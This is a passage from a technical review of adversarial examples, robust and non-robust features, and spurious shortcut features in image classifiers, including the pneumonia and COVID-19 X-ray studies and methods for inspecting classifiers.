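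These definitions don't quite match the intuitive idea. A feature can withstand small changes without meaning anything to a person, so a human-robust feature must also be one that people can perceive and use. The definition of a non-robust feature is also too broad. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that such a feature can be a robust feature combined with a useless fragile one. For example, if furriness is added to a meaningless number that tiny changes can swing widely, the sum predicts the label and an adversary can reverse it, but the fragile part carries no information. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow this, but reply that their experiments rule it out as an explanation of their results, because classifiers could not have learned the real classes from a fragile part that carried no information.

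### A worked example with 901 features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe an artificial task in which the most accurate classifier is also very fragile. In one version, each input has 901 numbers. The first is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of the other 900 is 0.1 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so any one of them alone predicts the label only about 54% of the time.

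Averaging the 900 weak features removes most of the noise. The average is still centred on 0.1 times the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√900, or 1/30. It therefore has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in one direction. If an adversary shifts every weak feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class, the centre moves from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy before and after the shift is

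$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{1/30}\right)=\Phi(3)\approx 99.9\%, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1-0.2}{1/30}\right)=\Phi(-3)\approx 0.1\%.$$

The same shift changes a first feature of 1 to 0.8, which has the same sign, so a classifier that uses only the first feature stays at 95%. A shift of 0.2 is a fifth of the noise in any one weak feature and would be hard to spot there. It does so much damage because all 900 shifts are in the same direction.

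With the best possible weighting of all 901 features, a classifier is right about 99.95% of the time on unchanged inputs, but the same attack reduces its accuracy to about 0.4%. The classifier does use the robust feature, but the weak features together have more influence on its output.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this trade-off applies to every classifier. If a classifier is wrong on a share *δ* of unchanged inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most 19*δ*. A classifier that is 99% accurate can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. The limit exists because the adversary can make one class look like the other. If the adversary shifts the weak features of an input labelled +1 whose first feature is right, that input looks just like an unchanged input labelled −1 whose first feature is wrong. The classifier can't classify both correctly.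 Inputs whose first feature is right make up 95% of the data and those whose first feature is wrong make up 5%, which gives the factor of 19.

Standard training leads to the fragile solution. For a version of the task with slightly stronger weak features, the paper proves that a standard linear classifier is more than 99% accurate on unchanged inputs but less than 1% accurate under attack. Adversarial training produces a classifier that is 95% accurate on both, so it would rank lower on ordinary test scores.

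### Separating the two kinds of feature in photographs

Nobody can list all the features in a real photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained classifiers to separate them. To build a "robust" training set, they first produced a classifier by adversarial training. For each training image *x*, say a dog, they took another training image at random, say a ship, and altered it over 1,000 steps to minimise

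$$\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2,$$

where *x*ᵣ is the altered image and *g* gives the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer. The altered ship, which now produced nearly the same activations as the dog, went into the new set with the label "dog". Because the starting image was random, whatever remained of the ship could not help to predict the label. In principle, only the features that the robust classifier used were still predictive.

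For comparison, they built a "non-robust" set in the same way from a classifier with standard training. The images in the robust set look like the objects their labels name. Those in the non-robust set look more like the images they started from, so a person would mostly see a ship labelled "dog". The researchers then trained new classifiers on each set and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs:

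| Training set | Training method | Accuracy on unchanged photographs | Accuracy under changes of size 0.25 | Accuracy under changes of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust set produced a far less fragile classifier, which suggests that much of the fragility comes from the data, not only the training method. But 48.2% is well below the 82.5% that adversarial training achieved, and the gap became a point of dispute.

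The researchers used a second pair of training sets to test whether non-robust features are enough on their own. For each photograph, they chose a target class, made a tiny change that led a standard classifier to assign the photograph to that class, and then labeled it with that class. To a person, the result is a normal photograph with a wrong label. In one set the targets were random, so a photograph's visible content was almost unrelated to its label. In the other, each class was relabeled as the next one in the list, so every cat had the label "deer" and every dog had the label "frog".

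Classifiers trained on these sets did surprisingly well on the original, correctly labelled test photographs. On CIFAR-10, those trained with random targets reached 63.3% accuracy and those trained with shifted targets reached 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The shifted labels make the stronger test because a classifier that had learned from the visible shapes in that set would call an ordinary dog a frog, so visible features could only lower its score on the real labels. The CIFAR-10 classifier gave the correct label for 43.7% of the test photographs and the shifted label for 16.2%. When the researchers used an adversarially trained classifier to make the tiny changes instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% correct and 65.5% shifted. Those changes apparently did not add strong non-robust features,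 so the new classifier learned the visible shapes with their wrong labels.

Together, these experiments show that patterns invisible to humans can support fairly accurate classification, and that classifiers learn them in standard training even when visible patterns also predict the training labels. The experiments don't measure how much an ordinary classifier, trained on correctly labelled photographs, relies on each kind of pattern.

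### Whether adversarial examples are bugs or features

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that an adversarial example made for one model often fools others, sometimes into giving the same wrong answer. This is hard to explain on the older view that adversarial examples are bugs, or accidental blind spots in a particular model. The post compares such a model to a hastily written program that passes its tests but fails elsewhere, and different hasty programs would be unlikely to share a bug. Features that the models share would explain why the same examples fool them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the set with shifted labels and found that the original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that learned most from that set.

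The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019, collected in Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one model but not other models trained in the same way. A classifier trained on those examples learns almost nothing about the real classes. He also described an artificial dataset that has no non-robust features but still produces a fragile classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist but claim that non-robust features are enough to make models vulnerable, whether or not there are other causes.

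In another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argues that the relabelling experiments are a special case of learning from another model's errors. He trained a model on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set. A model's mistakes are not random, so they can reveal something about the classes. That may be true, but in the set with random targets the label is unrelated to the original photograph, so almost everything the new classifier learns about the label must come from the tiny changes.

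"Almost" is needed because the tiny changes may slightly affect visible features too. Goh measured this effect in a second reply, *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), and found that it could account for a little of the accuracy on the set with random targets. The original researchers responded in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the set with shifted labels controls for this effect, since its visible features point to the wrong class. They also credited the replies with refining their understanding, for example by producing pictures of useful non-robust features.

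Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish non-robust features that are statistical quirks of the dataset from those that are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. They call the second kind "entangled" with robust features. To look for entangled features, they trained a classifier on photographs with tiny changes and random labels, so that it should have learned only non-robust features. They then tested it on images built so that only robust features should predict the label. If robust and non-robust features had nothing in common, the classifier would have scored about 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored between 21% and 23% on the test sets built from robust classifiers.

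With shifted labels, the scores were only 11% to 14%, but on nine ImageNet classes they were 22% to 24%, where guessing would score about 11%. Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features respond to fragments of meaningful patterns, which would make them less unfamiliar to humans than they look. This conclusion depends on the test images containing no separate non-robust features, and later work casts doubt on that.

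Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features should count as features. They point out that a meaningless mark can predict a label if someone has stamped it on every image in a class, so predicting labels is too easy a test. They argue that a real feature should also help models that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches of an image. They trained three kinds of these models on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear probe to each model to predict the classes. They divided each probe's accuracy by the accuracy of a probe on the same kind of model trained on the original images.

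On this measure, the robust images retained at least 79% of the original accuracy with every kind of training, while the non-robust images fell to 31% in the worst case. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. However, these shortcuts still predict labels on new photographs when a classifier learns from labels, which is how developers train many of the classifiers an inspector would examine. The finding is stronger evidence that features depend on the way of training than that the invisible patterns carry no information about the classes.

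Their other result is harder to dismiss. When they used AutoAttack, a more reliable combination of attacks, against classifiers trained on the robust images, they found little robustness. Even with ordinary labels, accuracy was about 19% under changes of size 0.5, and about 12% when the attack could change every colour value by up to 4/255. They doubt that anyone has extracted truly robust features from real photographs.

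Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. They trained four copies of a classifier from different random starting points, made adversarial examples for a fifth, and recorded how much each example changed the four copies' average answer, relative to the typical difference between two real photographs from the classes concerned. A value near 1 means that the copies respond as though the content had changed, which points to a shared feature, while a value near 0 points to a bug in the fifth classifier.

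The mixture depended heavily on the strength of the attack. When the attack could change each colour value by at most 1/255, 64.3% of the successful adversarial examples for a standard CIFAR-10 classifier scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs seem to need smaller changes, while stronger attacks mostly use features. The two kinds also behaved differently when the researchers randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, but about 86% of the examples deliberately made not to fool the copies returned to the correct label.

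Crawford and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiments. Training on the shifted labels gave 33.4% accuracy, lower than the original 43.7% but far above chance. When they built the same kind of training set from adversarial examples that did not fool the copies, accuracy was 7.8%, no better than guessing. Only some adversarial examples therefore carry information about the classes, so both sides of the 2019 exchange were partly right.

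The paper also offers an explanation for the weakness of the robust training set. Under changes of up to 8/255, a classifier trained on that set was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks on it exploited shared features rather than bugs, so non-robust features had apparently returned. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, and that a new classifier can learn those non-robust components. If so, the failure comes from trying to put robust features into a dataset and does not show that robust features don't exist. This explanation also weakens the inference from Springer's experiment, whose test images came from the same procedure, though it fits the idea of entanglement.

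The method assumes that copies trained from different starting points learn much the same features, which seems reasonable for the networks in the study but may not hold for all networks. The researchers think that bugs and feature-based examples lie on a continuum, so any cut-off, such as 0.1, is somewhat arbitrary.

### Confirming that a classifier relies on human-robust features

Suppose a developer wants to confirm that a cow classifier relies on features that people can see and that small changes do not reverse. Four checks bear on this, and the artificial task shows how their results should look in a clean case:

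| Check | Classifier that averages the 900 weak features | Classifier that uses only the first feature |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged inputs | 99.9% | 95% |
| Accuracy after shifts of 0.2 | 0.1% | 95% |
| Gradient of the score | 1/900 on each weak feature, 0 on the first | 1 on the first feature, 0 on the others |
| Accuracy with the first feature ablated | 99.9% | 50% (guessing) |
| Accuracy with the 900 weak features ablated | 50% (guessing) | 95% |

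Measuring accuracy under small changes is a behavioural test. The developer can do it without access to the model's internals, although access makes strong attacks easier to find. High accuracy means that the classifier doesn't depend heavily on anything the attack could reverse, but it doesn't show which features the classifier uses. The result applies only to the attacks and sizes of change that the developer tried. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the classifier trained on the robust set was 42.2% accurate when colour values could change by 3/255 and 2.0% accurate at 8/255.

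Low accuracy on the altered images may mean that the classifier relies on a non-robust feature or that the attack exploited bugs. The developer can train a few copies of the classifier and see whether the same images change their answers. If the images do, the classifiers probably share a non-robust feature.

The simplest saliency maps display input gradients. Tsipras and colleagues plotted these gradients for standard and adversarially trained networks, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping the values. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other parts of the image that matter to people, while those of the standard networks looked like noise. The researchers judged this by eye and called their experiments exploratory.

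Ilyas and colleagues explain the contrast with a simple model in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its average for the class divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement averages 1 or −1, depending on the class, with a variance of 1, and another averages 0.1 or −0.1 with a variance of 0.001. The weights are 1 and 100, so the gradient points almost entirely along the second measurement, even though the classes are ten times further apart on the first. This weighting makes sense because using the second measurement alone gives the right class 99.9% of the time, compared with only 84% for the first. Adversarial training roughly adds a constant to every variance. If the constant is 0.25, the weights become 0.8 and 0.4, and the gradient points mainly along the first measurement, where the classes visibly differ.

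If the gradient falls on the cow's outline, the classifier is sensitive to something there, but a saliency map can't show which property of the outline matters. A noisy gradient suggests that the classifier may use non-robust features, but it doesn't identify them.

Following the gradient further gives a better clue to the property. Tsipras and colleagues altered images step by step to increase the classifier's error, allowing much larger changes than in training (4.7 instead of 0.314 for one set of CIFAR-10 classifiers). With adversarially trained networks, the images took on recognisable characteristics of another class and could often pass for members of it. With standard networks, they looked like noisy versions of the originals. If a developer altered a photograph of a horse until the classifier classified it as a cow, and the main change was that grass appeared, they would have good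 reason to suspect that the classifier was using grass as a proxy.

Feature visualisation can show whether a unit responds to something recognisable. This is difficult for standard networks, as the non-robust training set shows. The last hidden layer responded to an altered ship much as it did to a dog, while a person still saw a ship. Researchers often make visualisations easier to read by restricting the search to natural-looking images, but Ilyas and colleagues warn that such restrictions can hide features that are predictive for the model. A clear picture of a cow's outline is therefore weaker evidence if it comes from a method that favours clear pictures. Feature visualisation also does not show whether the unit affects the label.

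Ablation tests that last point. If accuracy collapses when the developer switches off the units for the outline, the classifier depends on them. Switching off everything else can show that the outline units are enough for good accuracy, but not that the classifier relies on them when the other units are active. For example, the earlier classifier that gives all 901 features their best weights is still right 95% of the time with the weak features ablated, so the robust feature is sufficient for good accuracy. But the robust feature has little influence when the weak features are present. Ablating it reduces accuracy only from 99.95% to 99.9%, while shifting the weak features reduces accuracy to 0.4%.

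In a real network, the developer may be unable to remove one kind of feature without the other. If non-robust features are fragments of robust ones, a single unit may respond both to a cow's outline and to a faint texture along its edge, and ablating the unit removes both. The developer could then repeat the attack to see whether the network has become less fragile.

A classifier that passes all four checks probably depends on patterns that people can see, at least for photographs like those tested and changes like those tried. The evidence is strongest when ablating the visible features sharply reduces accuracy, because a feature can pass all the other checks and still contribute little to the answer.

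### Visible features can be spurious, and invisible ones can be predictive

None of these checks shows that the classifier uses the intended feature. Suppose the first feature in the artificial task stands for grass, and 95% of the cows in the data stand on it. Every number in the table stays the same. Grass is easy to see, tiny changes to the pixels don't remove it, the gradient is concentrated on it, and ablating it destroys the classifier's accuracy. Adversarial training would make matters worse by moving all the weight onto grass. Visible marks that hospitals leave on X-ray images can mislead a classifier in the same way.

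Conversely, a pattern that nobody can see may still predict the label outside the classifier's training data. Ilyas and colleagues tested the classifiers they had trained on relabelled images on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs collected separately by other researchers. The classifiers scored 55% with random targets and 44% with shifted ones, so the invisible patterns were not just quirks of the original collection.

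Whether such a pattern counts as a proxy depends on what the developer intended. If the goal is to label ordinary, untampered photographs correctly, giving up non-robust features lowers accuracy. On unchanged CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 95.3% with standard training and 90.8% with adversarial training. But a non-robust feature is a proxy, however well it predicts, if the developer wants the model to label photographs for reasons that people can check. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a model that relies on such features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. In their view, developers who want understandable models have to build human preferences about features into training.

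That would still leave a classifier able to use either the cow or the grass, since people can see both. An inspector still needs photographs that show one without the other to tell which one it uses.

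## Image classifiers that rely on backgrounds and hospital markers

Inspection has revealed many proxies that nobody planted. In a well-known early case, a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) made saliency maps for the classifier, and the maps often highlighted this text. When the researchers pasted the text onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

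### Finding spurious features in ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched for such proxies in all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a classifier choose a class when no object of that class is in the picture. For example, a bird feeder is harmful if the classifier labels a photograph of an empty feeder "hummingbird".

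They inspected a network with 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. The network's score for a class is a weighted sum of these units' activations plus a constant, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives a list of contributions to the score:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x), \qquad f_k(x) = \sum_j \psi_k(x)_j + b_k.$$

Here φ(*x*) is the list of activations for image *x*, *w*ₖ holds the weights for class *k*, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and *f*ₖ(*x*) is the score.

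The researchers then applied principal component analysis to these lists for the training images of each class. This method finds the directions in which the lists vary most around the class average. If some hummingbird photographs include a feeder and others don't, one direction may separate the two groups. The score then splits into one term for each direction:

$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = s_l\, d_l(x).$$

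Here *d*ₗ(*x*) measures how far the image lies from the class average along direction *l*, and *s*ₗ is how much a unit step in that direction adds to the score. Suppose the constant is 3, and a photograph of an empty feeder gets −2 from a component for the bird's body and 6 from a component for the feeder. Its score for "hummingbird" is 7, but would be 1 without the feeder's contribution. Since the terms add up to the score, a large α shows that the network uses the component, which a linear probe could not do, but people still have to work out what the component represents.

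Neuhaus and colleagues synthesised a picture for each of the 128 components that varied most. They started from a plain grey image and altered it over 200 steps to increase α. This method requires an adversarially trained network, because with an ordinary one the picture would look like noise. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class.

A machine-learning researcher then examined these ten components for every class. For each component, the researcher saw the synthetic picture, the five training images with the highest α, and saliency maps for all six. The researcher marked the component as spurious if it met three conditions:

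- The synthetic picture mainly showed something other than the class object.
- All five training images showed the same thing.
- The saliency maps fell mostly outside the class object.

Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked these and removed any they disagreed with, which left 322 in 233 classes. The second person checked only the components that the first had marked, so they could not catch any that the first had missed. The other 767 classes may therefore have spurious features too.

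### Testing the feature without the object

The labels were still human guesses, so the researchers tested them on real photographs. They sorted the nine million pictures in the OpenImages collection by α and examined the top 625 that the inspected network assigned to the class. They kept the pictures that showed no object of the class but that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to it. This left between 77 and 179 pictures per class. All four networks classified graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They also classified bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

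Since the researchers were looking for pictures that fool classifiers, these counts don't show how often the classifiers fail on ordinary photographs. To compare more networks, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 pictures for each of 100 spurious features, this time requiring each picture to fool only two of the four classifiers. They then measured the "area under the curve" (AUC), which here is the chance that a random photograph of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a random picture with only the spurious feature. An AUC of 1 means the network always ranks the real object higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

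The inspected network averaged 0.630. That figure may be unfairly low because the pictures were selected using the network's own components, but another adversarially trained network scored only 0.651. Three networks with higher accuracy, trained on the same 1,000 classes, scored between 0.803 and 0.882. Networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, scored between 0.893 and 0.921.

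Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mainly in the training set. If so, retraining on the same photographs would probably reproduce it.

They therefore offer a repair, SpuFix, that needs no retraining. It subtracts whatever the spurious components add to the score:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\},$$

where *S*ₖ is the set of spurious components for class *k*. In the earlier example, the empty feeder's score falls from 7 to 1. To repair a different network, the researchers look for the direction in its last hidden layer that best tracks α across the training images of the class, and remove the positive contribution of that direction instead.

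In the inspected network, the repair raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. The gains in other networks were smaller. VOLO-D5 improved from 0.882 to 0.907, and EVA-G/14, a large model trained on much more data, improved from 0.919 to 0.925, both with no loss of accuracy. The inspected network's larger gain is partly expected because the repair removes the same components that the researchers used to select the test pictures. The repair leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the network still detects the feeder.

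### Missing context and noisy backgrounds

A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, when the object is present but its usual context is missing. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021) looked for such failures in an ordinary ImageNet network. They took visual features from the last hidden layer of a second, adversarially trained network, then fitted a small decision tree to predict from those features when the first network would be wrong.

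The ordinary network misclassified 30.9% of purse photographs. Photographs with a weak buckle feature had an error rate of 41.8% and accounted for 64% of the network's errors on purses. For monasteries, the error rate was 24.8 percentage points higher when a greenery feature was weak.

In a study with 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, each examined two groups of failures, and ten could describe the features behind both. But the features come from a different network, so they describe the photographs and may not correspond to anything inside the network that fails, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge. The decision tree also finds only correlations. For example, monasteries without greenery might be harder to recognise because more of those photographs were taken indoors. The pictures Neuhaus and colleagues collected give more direct evidence, since they show how a classifier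 responds when the feature appears without the object.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, measured reliance on backgrounds without first naming any feature. They paid workers to outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, then added random noise either to the object or to everything around it. If *a*₍bg₎ is a network's accuracy with a noisy background, *a*₍fg₎ its accuracy with a noisy object, and *ā* the average of the two, its relative foreground sensitivity is

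$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. A network that is 80% accurate with noisy backgrounds and 60% accurate with noisy objects has a gap of 20 points out of a possible 60, so its RFS is 0.33. A negative RFS means that noise in the background lowered accuracy more than noise in the object did.

ResNets, a common type of network, had a much lower RFS with adversarial training than with standard training, which means the adversarially trained ones depended more on backgrounds. This fits the low scores of the two adversarially trained networks in the study by Neuhaus and colleagues.

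Moayeri and colleagues also checked how well saliency maps matched the outlines of the objects. The average match was similar for all the networks, even though their RFS differed widely. Someone comparing two networks by their saliency maps could therefore have missed a large difference in how much they relied on backgrounds. The noise test also has a weakness, because noisy backgrounds are unlike anything in the training photographs and may disrupt a network for that reason alone.

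### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

The clearest evidence of harm comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested each network on new X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and on X-rays from other hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

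| Training hospitals | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at outside hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals appeared to be by far the best, mostly because it could tell the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, where recognising the hospital couldn't help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

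They then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. When 5% of the training X-rays from each hospital showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Since the researchers changed only the rates, this is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a proxy. The gap is large, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

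To find out how a network could recognise a hospital, the researchers trained a separate one to do only that. It identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. They divided its last image layer into 49 regions and mapped how strongly each indicated the NIH. The maps highlighted the corners, including a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But the token was not essential, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

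These maps show that almost every part of the image contains information about the hospital, which suggests that covering the token would not have fixed the problem. The maps come from a different network, so they don't show which of this information the pneumonia networks used.

### COVID-19 classifiers and three kinds of evidence

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee inspected disease classifiers directly in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Early in the pandemic, many researchers had trained classifiers on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and X-rays without COVID-19 from another. Anything that distinguished the sources, such as the style of the markers, then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues built similar classifiers from 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH X-rays without COVID-19.

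The classifiers did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Classifiers trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the other set, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from a single region. Simpler networks didn't close the gap. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, the researchers eventually audited hundreds of models to allow for random variation in training.

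The researchers first used saliency maps to find out what the classifiers relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 would appear. They also often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use these areas to assess the disease.

Next, the researchers trained image-generating networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look as if they came from the positive set, and vice versa. The networks changed the opacity of the lungs as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and annotations and altered the image borders.

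The two methods largely agreed, pointing to markers, annotations and the edges of the image without ruling out that the classifiers also used real signs in the lungs. However, the generators had learned from the X-rays and not from the classifiers, so their images show how the two sets of data differ. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the new class, so the changes together included most of what the classifiers relied on, though some of the changes may not have mattered.

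DeGrave and colleagues tested whether particular features affected the model's predictions by editing X-rays by hand. In one pair, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, which divides them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's score as much, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score more. They also moved a patient's shoulders to the top of an image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive set, which multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

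The hand edits test behaviour and don't require access to the network's internals, but the researchers used saliency maps to decide which edits to try. Testing at new hospitals had shown only that something was wrong, and it can miss proxies that work at several hospitals. The difference in patient positioning appeared in both of the researchers' datasets, so a classifier could rely on it and still do well at the second hospital. The researchers also found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray passed through the chest from front or back, at hospitals the networks were not trained on. So a classifier could use these proxies, but this doesn't show that the COVID-19 classifiers did.

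### What has changed since these studies

Researchers trained the networks in the X-ray studies between 2018 and 2021, mostly using a single design called DenseNet-121. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning also affects other kinds of network and that adding data does not necessarily help. The paper presents software that checks collections of X-rays for problems before they are used for training.

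*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* similarly uses networks, called "detectives", that can each detect only one kind of shortcut, such as the sharpness of the image. If a detective can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, the shortcut exists in the data. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. These checks make it possible to remove a proxy before training, but only if someone has built a detective for it.

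*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method for ordinary photographs that finds proxies using only the probabilities a classifier returns, without access to its internals. A language model writes a short description, an image generator creates an image from it, and the classifier returns its probability for the chosen class. Language models then revise the description according to whether the probability is rising or falling, for up to 1,000 rounds. The method then ranks the individual words that produce the highest probabilities.

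UNBOX showed that water, waves and marine animals often triggered the class "snorkel" in a standard ResNet, even when no snorkel was present. In another network, ViT-B/16, any scene of someone typing could trigger "space bar", and classrooms could trigger "library". Carnemolla and colleagues also tried UNBOX on Waterbirds, an artificial test in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Standard training gives 97.3% accuracy on average but only 62.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. When the researchers used UNBOX's words to identify the unusual combinations and retrained the classifier to do well on them, accuracy on the worst combination rose to 88.6%. The same kind of retraining with the true backgrounds gave 89.9%.

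This weakens the case for looking inside a classifier to find proxies that people can see and name. It weakens the case less for proxies that are hard to put into words. UNBOX failed on "howler monkey", apparently because the network relied on subtle foliage textures. The method is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per round on two high-end processors, or up to four hours per class. Both classifiers were small by 2026 standards, so the results may not carry over to the largest vision models.

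### Who decides that a feature is spurious

None of these methods can determine whether a feature is spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues admit that a proper definition is difficult, since people also use context to recognise things. A brown shape in a eucalyptus tree is more likely to be a koala than the same shape on a roof. They therefore treat context as a problem only when it is enough by itself for the classifier to predict the class. An earlier search of ImageNet used looser criteria than theirs and reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, so the count depends heavily on the criteria.

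Singla and colleagues leave the decision to human experts. They distinguish a spurious feature, such as food in a photograph of a plate, from an overemphasised one, such as the buckle on a purse. The buckle is part of the purse, but the classifier depends on it too much. More photographs of empty plates would help with the food problem, and the researchers suggest hiding the buckle in some training photographs to correct the classifier's dependence on it.

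Removing a spurious feature can also lower accuracy. Singla and colleagues expect this to happen often, because such features do predict the label. Khani and Liang, cited by Moayeri and colleagues, found that removal can also affect some groups more than others. But lower accuracy doesn't always mean that the network has become worse at recognizing objects. When SpuFix reduced the inspected network's accuracy by 0.6 points, some of the new errors were on pictures labelled "puck" or "balance beam" in which the object was not visible, so the network had been getting them right only because of the background.

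Whether an X-ray model should use the hospital as evidence depends on what the tool is for. At the rates that Zech and colleagues report, the odds of a pneumonia label are about 43 times higher for an X-ray from Mount Sinai than for one from the NIH. A tool that estimates a patient's risk at those two hospitals could reasonably take this difference into account, as a doctor would, but a tool meant to report what is visible in the lungs should not. The difference is also no help in reading X-rays from Indiana. Part of it may come from the labels, because the Mount Sinai labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

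A feature can also predict the label at every hospital and still be the wrong one to use. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A classifier that detects the tube would score well wherever the X-rays include treated patients. In an emergency department, it could miss the patients who need the diagnosis because they have not yet been treated.

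## Tests with planted flaws and how often inspection finds them

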